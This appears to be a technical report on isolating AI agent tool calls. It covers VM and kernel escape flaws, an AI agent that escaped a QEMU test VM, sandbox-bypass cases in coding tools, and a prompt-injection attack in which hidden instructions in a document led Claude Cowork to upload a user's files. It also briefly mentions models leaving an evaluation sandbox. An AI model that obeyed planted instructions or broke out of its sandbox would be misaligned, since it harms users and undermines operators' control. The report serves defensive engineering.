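How useful the jailer is against an escape depends on which component has the flaw.

| Location of the flaw | What the attacker gets | Does confining the VMM help? | What needs an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virtual device | The VMM process | Yes, the attacker needs another flaw | The VMM |
| KVM | The host's kernel | Hardly | The host's kernel |
| Host code that handles guest traffic | The host's kernel | Hardly | The host's kernel |
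| The processor | Secrets from memory, but no control | No | Microcode and the host's kernel |

VENOM, disclosed in 2015, is a classic example of a flaw in an emulated device. A memory overflow in QEMU's virtual floppy-disk controller could let a guest run code in the QEMU process. QEMU included the controller even in virtual machines with no floppy drive, so those machines were exposed too. A QEMU update fixed the flaw.

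Firecracker has no floppy controller, but in 2019 its developers found a similar flaw, a buffer overflow in the virtual device for direct communication between host and guest. A guest could crash the VMM and might have been able to run code in it. Versions 0.18.1 and 0.19.1 fixed the error. Writing Firecracker in Rust did not prevent it, just as writing the Sentry in Go did not prevent the Sentry's memory error. A short device list reduces the number of such flaws, and the jailer limits what an attacker gains from those that remain.

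### Januscape: a flaw in KVM

KVM is part of the host's kernel, so a guest that exploits a flaw there bypasses the VMM and the jailer. One such flaw, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), became public on 6 July 2026. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) describes it as a use-after-free error in code that manages guest memory, present in Linux since 2010. A guest on an Intel or AMD machine could use it to crash the host or escape to it.

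The flaw affects nested virtualization, according to Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* (2026). When a guest runs its own virtual machines, an address needs three translations, but the processor can perform only two. KVM therefore combines two of them in software and must update the combined tables whenever the guest changes its own tables. This work is complicated and uses data that a hostile guest controls. Few tool calls need nested virtualization, except for some such as running a phone emulator, but Linux enables it by default.

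Accounts differ on what the public attack code does. Cozystack called it a working exploit, while Ubuntu says that it only demonstrates a crash and that "some reports" claim a full exploit exists. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) gives a reason to believe those reports, since Google's reward programme for KVM flaws offers $250,000 for a full escape. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known real attacks at the time.

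Patched kernels came out on 4 July, two days before the flaw became public, but many operators couldn't install them immediately. Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes machines, had no patched version on the day of disclosure, so its users could only turn off nested virtualization and wait, according to Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026). The second CVE in that title is a closely related flaw in the same part of KVM. Both must be fixed in the host's kernel, so a cloud customer who updates only the guest remains exposed until the provider patches the host.

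Moving to Arm processors would have avoided Januscape, but The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026) reports that the same researcher had already shown an escape on Arm in June. That escape, ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), combined a race condition with a use-after-free in KVM's emulated Arm interrupt controller. It was the first publicly demonstrated guest escape through KVM on Arm. One person found both flaws within weeks, along with Dirty Frag, so KVM probably contains more.

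### PwnEscape: a flaw in the host's network code

A flaw that became public in October 2026 allowed an escape even though KVM and the VMM worked correctly. It was found through a public challenge by Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes for code from AI agents.

Vercel's sandboxes run on physical machines rented from Amazon. Each sandbox runs the customer's code in a container inside its own Firecracker microVM. Vercel (2026) counts only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that an attacker already has full control of the guest kernel. Before the challenge, the company's chief technology officer had directed an AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a program to search for flaws.

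The challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September and offered up to $1 million in total, with at most $50,000 for one report. Vercel paid only for attacks that researchers demonstrated on a live sandbox. They could try to break out of the microVM, crash or read another customer's sandbox, or get past the host-enforced network rules. Vercel did not pay for breaking out of the inner container into the guest.

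*PwnEscape* (Yibelo, 2026) reports that Vercel's final tally had one critical finding, which Paulos Yibelo and the security company pwn.ai discovered within three days. The flaw, now CVE-2026-99999, was in the Linux network code that handles a guest's packets on the host. The host kernel didn't sufficiently check a packet's checksum information before acting on it. The guest kernel writes this information, so an attacker needs control of the guest but no flaw in Firecracker.

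The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a guest in Vercel's production sandboxes could read about 32 bytes of host memory for each packet it sent, which Vercel confirmed. The same flaw also crashed a host and ran code on it with administrator rights, but only on the researcher's own machines, which imitated Vercel's setup. Yibelo said this second result was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment."

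According to Vercel, none of the reports it received demonstrated access to customers' data or secrets. The leak was still serious because a shared host's memory can hold data from many customers, and 32 bytes is the size of a typical encryption key. An attacker could also repeat the process to collect one megabyte with 32,768 packets, which is not many for a modern network. The value of that data would depend on which parts of memory leaked.

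The headline of *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026) said that Vercel had confirmed a full escape from the virtual machine, but Vercel had confirmed only the memory leak in production. On 8 November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported that pwn.ai had demonstrated code running as root on the host of a Firecracker virtual machine. This supports the laboratory result but is not evidence of a full escape on Vercel's systems.

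Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which adds the missing check at five places in the kernel's network code. He called it "a defence in depth measure" and mentioned a fuller check at the point where packets enter the kernel. More corrections may follow, so operators should keep installing kernel updates. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Nobody has reported a real attack that used it.

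Blanco (2026), in *PwnEscape*, concludes that the host's network code is part of the isolation boundary. Network access therefore affects how likely an escape is, as well as what a call can reach. A microVM with no network card can't send a packet, so it can't reach this flaw. A firewall rule that blocks every destination may not be enough, because the host's kernel has to process a packet before it can reject it. Many tool calls, such as a Python script that adds up a spreadsheet, don't need a network card, and the controller can exchange data with them over the direct channel.

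gVisor would probably have made the flaw harder to reach, since the Sentry and not the sandboxed program prepares packets for the host. An attacker who had taken over the Sentry would have had more control over them.

### Processor side channels

All sandboxes on a machine share its processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain, for example in its cache. An attacker can sometimes work out secrets from these traces by measuring how long later operations take. The tables that separate guest memory from host memory don't prevent this, because the attacker's program never reads the secret directly.

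Retbleed, the processor flaw on gVisor's list that a virtual machine would not have stopped either, was an attack of this type. It became public in 2022 and affected AMD and Intel processors. The fix combined changes to the Linux kernel with new microcode, the processor's own low-level software. The kernel changes slow some programs down, so performance enthusiasts occasionally turn them off, but the extra speed isn't worth the risk on a machine that runs untrusted code.

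Operators can also keep sandboxes from sharing a processor core at the same time. Firecracker's developers recommend turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two threads at once, although this reduces computing capacity somewhat. They also advise against letting the host merge identical memory pages from different guests, because timing differences can reveal what another guest has in memory. The only thorough solution is a separate physical machine for each customer, which few services can afford for every tool call.

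Short-lived sandboxes help more against speculative-execution attacks such as Retbleed than against an ordinary escape. In the original experiments, Retbleed leaked at most about 4 kilobytes a second, and an attacker must first locate the secret. A sandbox that lasts for one ten-second call leaves far less time for this than a session sandbox that stays up all day.

### An AI agent against a virtual machine

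*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an August test at the security company Trail of Bits in which an AI agent escaped a conventional QEMU virtual machine three times while Dinaburg progressively updated the host. Dinaburg concludes that a virtual machine alone can no longer contain a sufficiently capable agent.

The test machine was an easier target than a well-run cloud host because it was a developer's computer running an older Debian release with the kernel's side-channel protections turned off. The first of the three counted escapes used Januscape and froze the host without succeeding cleanly. Another depended on an outdated user-mode networking library that Firecracker doesn't use. Even after Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU with only the necessary features, the agent found previously unknown flaws, including one in a component for speeding up old versions of Windows.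 Firecracker has no comparable component, and an agent that took over its VMM would still have had to get past the jailer.

The result about the host's kernel applies better to Firecracker, because Firecracker relies on the same KVM as QEMU and a hardened VMM does not fix a flaw in that kernel. The agent also worked for about twelve hours with little guidance, reading source code and abandoning approaches that failed. An attacker with such an agent could develop an exploit on a private copy of the target, then use it in one short call.

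Reports on Firecracker are brief. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) says it "provided some containment" but vulnerabilities remained. Antipov writes that it withstood a similar test about a month before the news of PwnEscape. Vercel's challenge is stronger evidence than either, because many researchers had two weeks, live targets and a financial incentive. They produced one critical finding, and an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the reasoning under human direction. The flaw was in the host's kernel, like Januscape, so operators who already use Firecracker with its jailer will probably gain more from installing kernel updates within days than from looking for an even smaller VMM.

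A host that suddenly freezes is also worth investigating before anyone restarts it. Dinaburg had to reboot the test machine by hand when the agent's attempts locked it up, and on a production host a crash like that may be the only visible sign of an attack that hasn't worked yet.

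## Damage that needs no escape from the kernel boundary: shared files, network access and credentials

Suppose the agent runs `npm install` in a microVM that code cannot escape. npm has to write to the project folder, so the controller has shared that folder with the sandbox. The folder contains a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, and this one holds the key to the company's database. npm also has to download packages, so the network rules allow access to the npm registry and some common development services, one of which rents out online storage. A malicious install script in one of the packages reads the key and uploads it to the attacker's account with that storage service.

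The script does all of its damage with access it was given, so an operator can reduce that damage only by changing which files, network destinations and credentials the call gets.

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own microVM. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 flaws from 2026 in this product. Nearly all concern how a sandbox shares files, uses the network or handles credentials, and none is in the guest kernel, KVM or the processor.

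### Which files go in

Even a read-only mount lets the script read the key. Anthropic warns about this in its guide to deploying agents securely and suggests copying in only the source files the task needs.

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways to handle project files in Docker Sandboxes. By default, `sbx run` shares the current folder with the sandbox and gives it full write access. In clone mode, the sandbox gets a read-only view of the developer's Git repository and makes a private copy to work on. The developer then fetches the agent's commits and decides which to merge. A mountless sandbox gets no project folder.

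Clone mode is the best fit for most coding tasks, but it wouldn't have protected the database key. The read-only view covers the whole repository folder, including files Git ignores, and `.env` is usually one of them. Docker advises keeping secrets outside that folder.

Full write access to a shared folder can also affect files outside it. A hard link gives an existing file a second name, and Docker applies its rules only to the name in the shared folder. If the file also has a name outside the folder, the agent's changes appear there too. For example, the package manager pnpm can use hard links to share one copy of a package among several projects, so malicious code in one sandbox might alter the package for all of them.

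When a tool has to write files, the copy-on-write layer described earlier lets the controller hold the changes back for review. The reviewer needs to check more than the changed source files, because `git diff` doesn't show the folder that holds Git hooks, which are small programs that Git runs on events such as a commit.

### Flaws in the sharing service

The host program that opens shared files for a microVM handles requests from hostile code, which makes it part of the boundary.

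In September 2026, Docker disclosed two flaws in such programs, both of which involved symbolic links, file-system entries that redirect to another path. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) gives the details:

- CVE-2026-77179 was in the file-sharing server on macOS, which could follow a link out of the shared folder when it reopened a deleted file. Code in the sandbox could read or change any file that the host account running the virtual machine could access, and possibly run programs on the host. Docker rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10.
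- CVE-2026-79994 was in a relay that connects the sandbox to Unix sockets, through which programs on one machine talk to each other. The relay checked that a socket was in the shared folder, then connected by name, and the sandbox could change where the name led in between. It could thus reach other services on the host. Docker rated this one 8.7.

Version 0.42.0, released on 7 September, fixes both flaws. Docker has reported no attacks that used them, and it advises people who can't update to use clone mode and avoid writable mounts. Both flaws allowed a full escape, even though the virtual machine's memory isolation worked as designed. Docker's documentation had said since March that the sandbox doesn't follow links out of the shared folder, so operators who relied on it had no reason to expect the problem.

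Kata Containers had a similar fault in its newer runtime. *CVE-2026-47243* (Bombo, 2026) reports that version 3.30 ran the file-sharing helper as root, with its sandbox and seccomp filter turned off. An attacker with root privileges in the guest could use a link to escape. Version 3.31.0 fixes the fault. Running the helper with few privileges, as gVisor does with the Gofer, would have limited the damage.

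A read-only setting can also fail. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how Docker Sandboxes applied the setting only inside the guest, while the host still accepted writes through another path. An operator can catch this kind of mistake by harmlessly testing writes to the folder through every route the sandbox offers, though finding all the routes may take some work.

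These cases make Firecracker's lack of folder sharing look more like an advantage. Copying files has similar problems, since stack.watch also lists link-handling flaws in Docker's copy command and in a library for unpacking archives. But the controller chooses when to copy, whereas a sharing service is exposed to hostile requests for as long as the sandbox runs.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

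Even a flawless sharing service passes on whatever the agent writes. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar describe seven ways around the sandboxes of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent left the sandbox intact and wrote a file it was allowed to write, which a trusted program on the host later ran or loaded.

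In one finding, the agent built into the code editor Cursor could replace the copy of the Python interpreter that Python projects often contain. To find out what the project used, Cursor's Python extension would then start the replacement outside the sandbox, with the developer's rights. Cursor has fixed this, in version 3.1.2 according to Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*.

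In another case, CVE-2026-48124, Cursor treated a settings file meant for Claude Code as its own and ran the commands listed in it. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0. Miner points out that as tools adopt each other's file formats, more files can start a program, and nobody keeps a complete list of them.

Two of the findings worked differently. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex let certain commands skip approval because their names looked harmless, such as `git show`, which normally only displays information but can write files with some options. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0. In the other, agents could reach the developer's home folder through the Docker daemon. Cursor closed that route, OpenAI classed the report as informational, and the Gemini CLI team referred to its documentation.

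Google downgraded both reports about Antigravity because it considered the attacks difficult to carry out. That is a fair point about likelihood, since the user first has to trust a malicious repository or fall for a trick. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has a reason to present the problem as large. Still, other companies have found the same fault in their own tools. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) reports that Claude Code's sandbox protected one of its settings files only if the file already existed. Otherwise, code in the sandbox could create the file, and Claude Code would run the file's commands on the host at its next start. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

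In Docker's case, CVE-2026-121614, some of the Git commands that Docker runs on the host applied settings that a sandbox with write access could have changed. One of those commands fetches the agent's work in clone mode, so a developer who had once used a writable mount and then switched to clone mode for safety could still have run the attacker's program. Version 0.50.0 fixes the flaw.

Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start something on the host, and running helper programs under the same limits as the agent. If the Python extension also runs in the sandbox, for example, a fake interpreter gains no additional access. Approval is the weaker measure because people readily click through prompts. No list of special files covers malicious code in the application itself. If the developer merges that code and starts the application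 on the laptop, the code runs with the developer's rights, so the test run should be in a sandbox too.

### Which connections to allow

A sandbox should start with no network access. Preferably, it should also have no network card, because of flaws like PwnEscape. If a call needs the network, the operator adds an allowlist. Allowlist options differ in how much they check.

| The rule checks | Example | What it still lets through |
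|---|---|---|
| Address and port | The registry's IP address, port 443 | Traffic to any other site at the same address |
| Hostname | `registry.npmjs.org` | Any request to that service, from any account |
| HTTP request | Downloads from the registry, but no publishing | Data hidden in a permitted request |

Network rules that filter by IP address are the least precise, because large providers serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses. In Wang and Zheng's example, a model that legitimately calls OpenAI's service can also reach an attacker's endpoint through the same permitted address.

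Sandboxes that restrict network access by hostname usually use a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards a connection only if its hostname is on an allowlist. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox relies on the hostname supplied by the program making the request and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic therefore warns of domain fronting, in which a program gives the proxy an allowed hostname but sends an encrypted request for a different site hosted by the same provider.

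To check the contents of a request, the proxy has to decrypt it, inspect it and encrypt it again. The operator must install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the connection, and some programs still reject it. This setup takes more work to maintain, and it gives the proxy access to every password sent through it. I think the effort is worthwhile mainly for services where outsiders can open accounts or post content.

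Those services are common on default lists. Docker's *Local policy* describes a preset called Balanced, which blocks everything except AI services, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services. Since version 0.35.0, Balanced has also allowed Azure Blob Storage, where anyone can rent space, so the theft at the start of this section would work under it. Docker says one of its default entries, `*.googleapis.com`, covers many services besides AI. An operator can print the active rules with `sbx policy ls` and delete any the task doesn't need. The strictest preset, Locked Down, blocks even the model's provider until somebody allows it.

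### Name lookups and metadata services

Before a program connects to a site, it sends a name server a query for the site's address. The name server may forward the query to a server that the domain's owner runs. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data inside the names that sandboxed code looks up, even if the sandbox blocks every connection to a site.

Until 2026, the allowlist in Docker Sandboxes covered web traffic but not name lookups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). Docker now applies the same policy to both. BeyondTrust (2026) found the same gap in an AWS service that runs Python code for agents. It affected a network mode that AWS called "Sandbox" and had advertised as completely isolated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS at first considered the behaviour intended and changed its documentation.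 AWS later closed the gap, and BeyondTrust wrote in April that attackers can no longer send data out through name lookups.

Network rules can also disappear after a restart. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after the Docker daemon restarted. Tests of the rules should therefore include a restart.

A metadata service is dangerous because it gives the sandbox credentials. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* examines this risk in the same AWS code service, much of which runs on Firecracker. Firecracker also has its own optional metadata service, at the address AWS uses for ordinary virtual machines. The VMM answers requests to this service itself, so they never reach the host's firewall. The operator has to leave the service off or keep valuable data out of it.

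The damage depends on what the credentials permit. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the default role in AWS's starter kit for agents could include full access to the account's stored secrets and read access to all of its S3 storage, neither of which is needed by a script that only adds up a spreadsheet.

### When the allowed service is the way out

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork could contact only a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor hid instructions and a key to its own Anthropic account in a document. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The Decoder reports that no step required human approval and that the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model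 at the time.

The hostname and type of request were correct, but the account was wrong. To block such a request, the proxy has to control which account it uses, for example by removing any key that comes from the sandbox and inserting the operator's own.

Sandboxed code can also attack a service it is allowed to contact. Suppose a company lets the code contact only its internal package server, which has its own internet connection. A flaw in that server could give the code the internet access that the sandbox denies it. Operators should patch such a server as urgently as the sandbox and give it few permissions. *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* (Karliner, 2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models left an evaluation sandbox, as evidence that sandboxing an agent doesn't amount to containing it.

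### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

A credential proxy lets sandboxed code use a service without holding the credential. Suppose `npm install` has to download a private package from GitHub. In the setup that Docker's *Manage credentials* describes, the sandbox gets a random placeholder instead of the developer's access token, and npm sends the placeholder with its request. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the rules permit the destination, then replaces the placeholder with the real token from the host. GitHub accepts the request and returns the package to npm.

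If the install script steals the placeholder, the attacker gets a string that is useless anywhere else. The proxy replaces it only in encrypted requests to hosts the developer has named, and only in certain headers (the labelled fields at the top of a request), but it has to decrypt the traffic to do so. Anthropic also suggests the method used by Red Hat's Python tool, where a program outside the sandbox makes the request, so nothing has to be decrypted. That program then needs protection too. Docker warns that local MCP servers run on the host with the host's permissions, even when the agent calling them is in a microVM.

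The proxy can leak credentials, for instance if a service repeats the token in an error message. Docker's proxy searches replies for custom secrets it has inserted and masks them, including in several common encodings, but Docker says it can't recognize every form. stack.watch lists two further faults from October 2026. In CVE-2026-105570, the proxy treated hostnames as case-sensitive, so a login could return real tokens to the sandbox unmasked. In CVE-2026-105452, it could forward a credential supplied by the sandbox alongside its own, and some services might then assign the request to an attacker's account. This makes the method used in the Cowork attack possible again. Anyone who relies on the proxy should run a current release.

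### Misuse of an approved request

A credential proxy can't determine which program inside the sandbox sent a request or why. If its rules allow the agent to create pages on GitHub, the install script can publish the company's source code there, and the proxy will attach the developer's token to the request. The attacker can use the token this way without having a copy of it, as long as the sandbox is running.

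SSH keys have the same weakness. By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds the private keys and signs login requests. The install script can't copy a key, which is an improvement over the example at the start of the report. But any process in the sandbox can request a signature, so the script can log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow it to reach. It makes sense to turn forwarding off for a package installation.

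More specific rules help. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a Git proxy used when Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers. The proxy attaches the token only after checking that the agent is pushing to the branch the user configured. A hijacked agent can still push bad code to that branch, but it can't overwrite other branches, and somebody can review the code before merging it.

The token should also have narrow permissions and a short lifetime. GitHub lets developers create a token that can only read packages, so a script can't use it to publish source code. A short lifetime mostly limits later use of a leaked token. It does little against a script that acts immediately, so narrow permissions matter more for a single call.

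### Splitting the task into stages

A sandbox is most dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted content and a connection to the outside. Wang and Zheng note that a legitimate task often needs all three, so no set of rules for a single sandbox can separate them. Their answer is to split the task into stages with different rights, connected only by explicit channels. Applied to the web application from the first section, this could look as follows:

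| Stage | Files | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | The list of dependencies | The package registry | A read-only token through the proxy, if a package is private |
| Install and test | The packages and a copy of the source code | None | None |
| Upload | The reviewed changes | The code repository | Permission to push to one branch, through the proxy |

The download stage has a network connection but no source code, and npm doesn't run install scripts there. The malicious script first runs in the second stage, where it can read the source code but has no connection to send it over. The database key isn't available in that stage. The upload stage has a connection, but it runs no code from the packages.

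This is somewhat less convenient. Some packages download additional programs while they install, so installation fails without a network unless the operator fetches the files beforehand. Tests that need a database have to use a local one with invented data.

The channels between stages also need checks. The script can hide a copy of private data in a file that the last stage will upload, which is a serious leak if the repository is public. Someone therefore has to review the changes before the upload, and the controller should pass on only the files that the task was supposed to change.

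The model can also become an unintended channel, as in the earlier example of the poisoned test suite. Wang and Zheng refer to designs that use two models, where the one that reads untrusted text cannot use powerful tools. A simpler precaution is for the controller to write the upload command itself and accept only the pass-or-fail result and the reviewed files from the test stage.

Docker Sandboxes supports limited credential staging. A setup package can request a credential for installation only, and the proxy stops attaching it before the agent starts. However, if the agent has any other credential for the same domain, the proxy continues to attach credentials to requests there. A registry used both during installation and by the agent therefore needs a token that is safe in both stages.

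## What isolation costs per call: start-up time, running speed and memory

The controller has to start more sandboxes when a task is split into stages, and many more when every call gets a new one. Each sandbox takes time to start, may slow down the program inside it and uses memory while it exists.

### A formula for the cost of many calls

If an agent makes *n* calls one after another, they take roughly this long:

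**total time = n × (start + work × (1 + overhead) + cleanup)**

"Start" is the time to create the sandbox. "Work" is how long the command would take without one, and "overhead" is the fraction by which the sandbox slows it down. "Cleanup" is the time to delete the sandbox. A controller can usually return the result before it deletes the sandbox, so cleanup uses machine capacity but rarely delays the result.

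Suppose an agent makes 200 calls with 50 milliseconds of work each, such as listing a folder or running a short Python snippet. In their paper on Sandlock, Wang and Zheng list start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker. Ignoring overhead and cleanup, the totals are:

| Start-up time per call | 200 calls alone | With 3 seconds of model time before each call |
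|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 11.2 s | 611.2 s |
| 100 ms | 30 s | 630 s |
| 200 ms | 50 s | 650 s |
| 300 ms | 70 s | 670 s |

Excluding model time, the slowest sandbox takes more than six times as long as the fastest. The difference is 59 seconds, which adds less than 10% to a job that takes over ten minutes once model time is included. The controller can hide this delay by creating the sandbox while the model is still writing the command.

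Measurements of complete agents mostly support this. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave several models a container to work in and found that running commands took less than 4% of the total time. *Airlock* (2026) tested an agent with and without the sandboxing system it describes. Sandboxing lengthened the average local tool call by 23%, from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds, but the average task by only 7%, because model calls made up over 70% of the time.

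Start-up time matters more when no model runs between calls, for example when a script tests 200 programs in separate sandboxes. It also matters when a lot of other software has to start with the sandbox. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that setting up the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time, about as much as the model's reasoning. Repeating that setup for every call would be far too slow.

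Tool servers can cause a similar delay. *Cartograph* (2026) reports that a Python tool server takes about 400 milliseconds to start, plus 250 to exchange the opening MCP messages. The total is more than twice the longest start-up time in the table. A controller can avoid repeating this delay on every call by keeping a trusted server running and sandboxing only the commands that the server launches.

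### Measured start-up times

Wang and Zheng measured only one of the four start-up times, the one for Sandlock, which they built. They ran `/bin/echo`, which prints a line and exits, 20 times on a Linux workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. The median run in Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds, roughly 5 more than without a sandbox. Ordinary Docker, not the rootless version in their list, was about 44 times slower, which works out to some 260 milliseconds. They didn't benchmark gVisor or Firecracker, and the comparison table that includes those two figures gives no method for them.

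The result for Sandlock is believable, since it has no image to prepare. The other figures need better evidence.

*Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) reports how long a small web server took to answer its first request in a new sandbox, measured 1,000 times for each system on a 20-core Intel server. The median was 3.3 milliseconds for an ordinary process, 161 for gVisor, 1,055 for Firecracker when it booted Linux and 69 for Firecracker when it restored a snapshot. About one gVisor start in a hundred took 1.19 seconds or longer, so an agent making 200 calls would meet such a delay about twice.

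Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, measured the complete start of a container on an eight-core server that already had the image. They averaged five runs:

| Sandbox | Time to start a container |
|---|---|
| Docker | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms |

At 2.4 seconds per start, creating sandboxes for 200 calls would take eight minutes. That delay is noticeable even next to the time the model takes to respond, so anyone who wants a fresh microVM for every call needs snapshots or a warm pool.

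Neither group is neutral. Segarra and colleagues compare the systems above with Nanvix, an operating system they developed for small virtual machines. Moore and Zenla compare them with virtual machine software for containers made by their employer, Edera.

Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, tested only Docker, on three kinds of machine with 50 runs on each. A small container took 568 milliseconds to start on a cloud machine with a solid-state disk, 1,157 on the same type of machine with a hard disk, and 1,528 in Docker Desktop on a Mac. Start-up times on the Mac also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about half a second. A developer who tries disposable containers on a Mac laptop may therefore get a much worse impression of them than on a Linux server.

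Creating the namespaces took about 8 milliseconds, less than 1.5% of the total. Most of the rest went to Docker's own software and to storage. gVisor's performance guide also reports that most of the start-up time in its tests came from Docker, and it suggests calling the gVisor runtime directly. For a controller that makes many short calls, doing so could save more time than switching to a weaker isolation boundary.

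### Why the figures for one product disagree

Published start-up times for Firecracker differ by a factor of 35, mainly because people time different things.

| Start-up time | What the clock measured | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 69 ms | Restoring a snapshot, until a web server answered | Segarra and colleagues |
| About 100 ms | Not stated | Wang and Zheng |
| 125 ms | Booting a minimal guest, until its first program started | AWS's design figure from 2020 |
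| 1,055 ms | Booting Linux, until a web server answered | Segarra and colleagues |
| 2,422 ms | Booting Linux and starting a container in it | Moore and Zenla |

AWS's engineers also reported in 2020 that Firecracker could create up to 150 microVMs a second on one host, each using less than 5 MB of extra memory. The VMM achieved these figures with a very small guest. Vendors and comparison tables still repeat the 125-millisecond boot time as if it were the wait before a tool runs. Moore and Zenla note that their own figure is higher because it covers the container's complete start, not just the boot.

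The test setup can affect start-up time as much as the choice of sandbox. In the snapshot test, a separate script created Firecracker's network device with administrator rights, and Segarra and colleagues say the call to `sudo` alone added more than 10 of the 69 milliseconds. In Moore and Zenla's tests, Docker containers took 572 milliseconds to start when the server ran ordinary Linux with KVM, but 381 milliseconds when the same server ran Edera's software underneath. Moore and Zenla don't explain why the additional layer made Docker faster, and the difference of 191 milliseconds is larger than the gap between Docker and gVisor in their results.

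An operator comparing sandboxes should measure the time from the model's request to the first line of output, using the image and machine type the agent will use. It helps to run each test at least a few hundred times and record the slowest 1% as well as the median.

### Images and libraries

All of these tests began with the image already on the machine. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up time when the image had to be downloaded first. With an image that included three large Python packages and a network connection of one gigabit per second, the sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15.0 seconds of that, and starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1 seconds.

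Image size affects start-up time much less once the image is on the machine. In Khan's tests on a solid-state disk, start-up times varied by only 2.5% between images of 5 and 155 MB.

Loading libraries can still take longer than starting the sandbox. When Python first imports a package, it compiles the source code into an intermediate form called bytecode and normally saves it for next time. Sivaraman and colleagues timed imports of three packages, which took 2.7–7.3 seconds each without saved bytecode and 1.0–2.8 seconds with it. A disposable sandbox loses any bytecode saved during the call, so the next call must compile the packages again. Including the bytecode in the image is an easy way to save several seconds per call.

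Restoring a snapshot taken after the import was faster still, at 0.29–0.42 seconds. From 50 test snapshots, the researchers derived a rule for the time a restore takes:

**restore time in seconds = 0.32 + 0.0031 × snapshot size in MB**

By this rule, a 32 MB snapshot takes about 0.42 seconds to restore, and a 500 MB one takes about 1.9. A single snapshot with every popular library would therefore slow down the many scripts that need only a few of them. Readie, the researchers' system, keeps a set of small snapshots and picks the one with the lowest expected total time for restoring it and importing the libraries it lacks. The savings depend on having the right snapshot. In one example, a snapshot restored in 0.44 seconds but lacked PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, and importing that from disk took another 14.8 seconds.

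It is hard to predict which libraries a session will need. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions in one study, the agent imported new packages after its first piece of code.

Downloads become a bigger problem when many sandboxes start at once. DeepSeek trains its agents on a platform that creates about three million sandboxes on a typical day in one of its units. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) started 8,192 containers across ten machines and timed a real evaluation job. The job took over 60 minutes when the machines downloaded full images and about 35 minutes when they fetched only the parts that programs read, which was as fast as having every image on the local disk. In the images they sampled, programs read only 4–13% of the data.

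### Running speed

None of the four designs slows down pure calculation much. How much a command slows down depends on its system calls, file access and network traffic.

A single tool call can start many programs. *AgentLens* (2026) found a median of about 117 program starts per call for the agent framework MetaGPT and 52 for SWE-agent, but only 3 for the framework with the fewest. Each start needs many system calls to open files and load libraries, so a small delay on each system call, as in gVisor, can be noticeable with one agent but not with another.

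*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports gVisor's overhead at a healthcare technology company that runs nine agents. With gVisor, opening a TCP connection took about 2–5 milliseconds longer, and sequential file reads were about 20–40% slower. Maiti considers this acceptable because each model call took 500–3,000 milliseconds. The paper doesn't say how the company measured the delays, so the figures are more useful as a rough guide than as a benchmark. Slow file access also matters much less for an agent that mostly waits for a model than for one that mostly compiles software.

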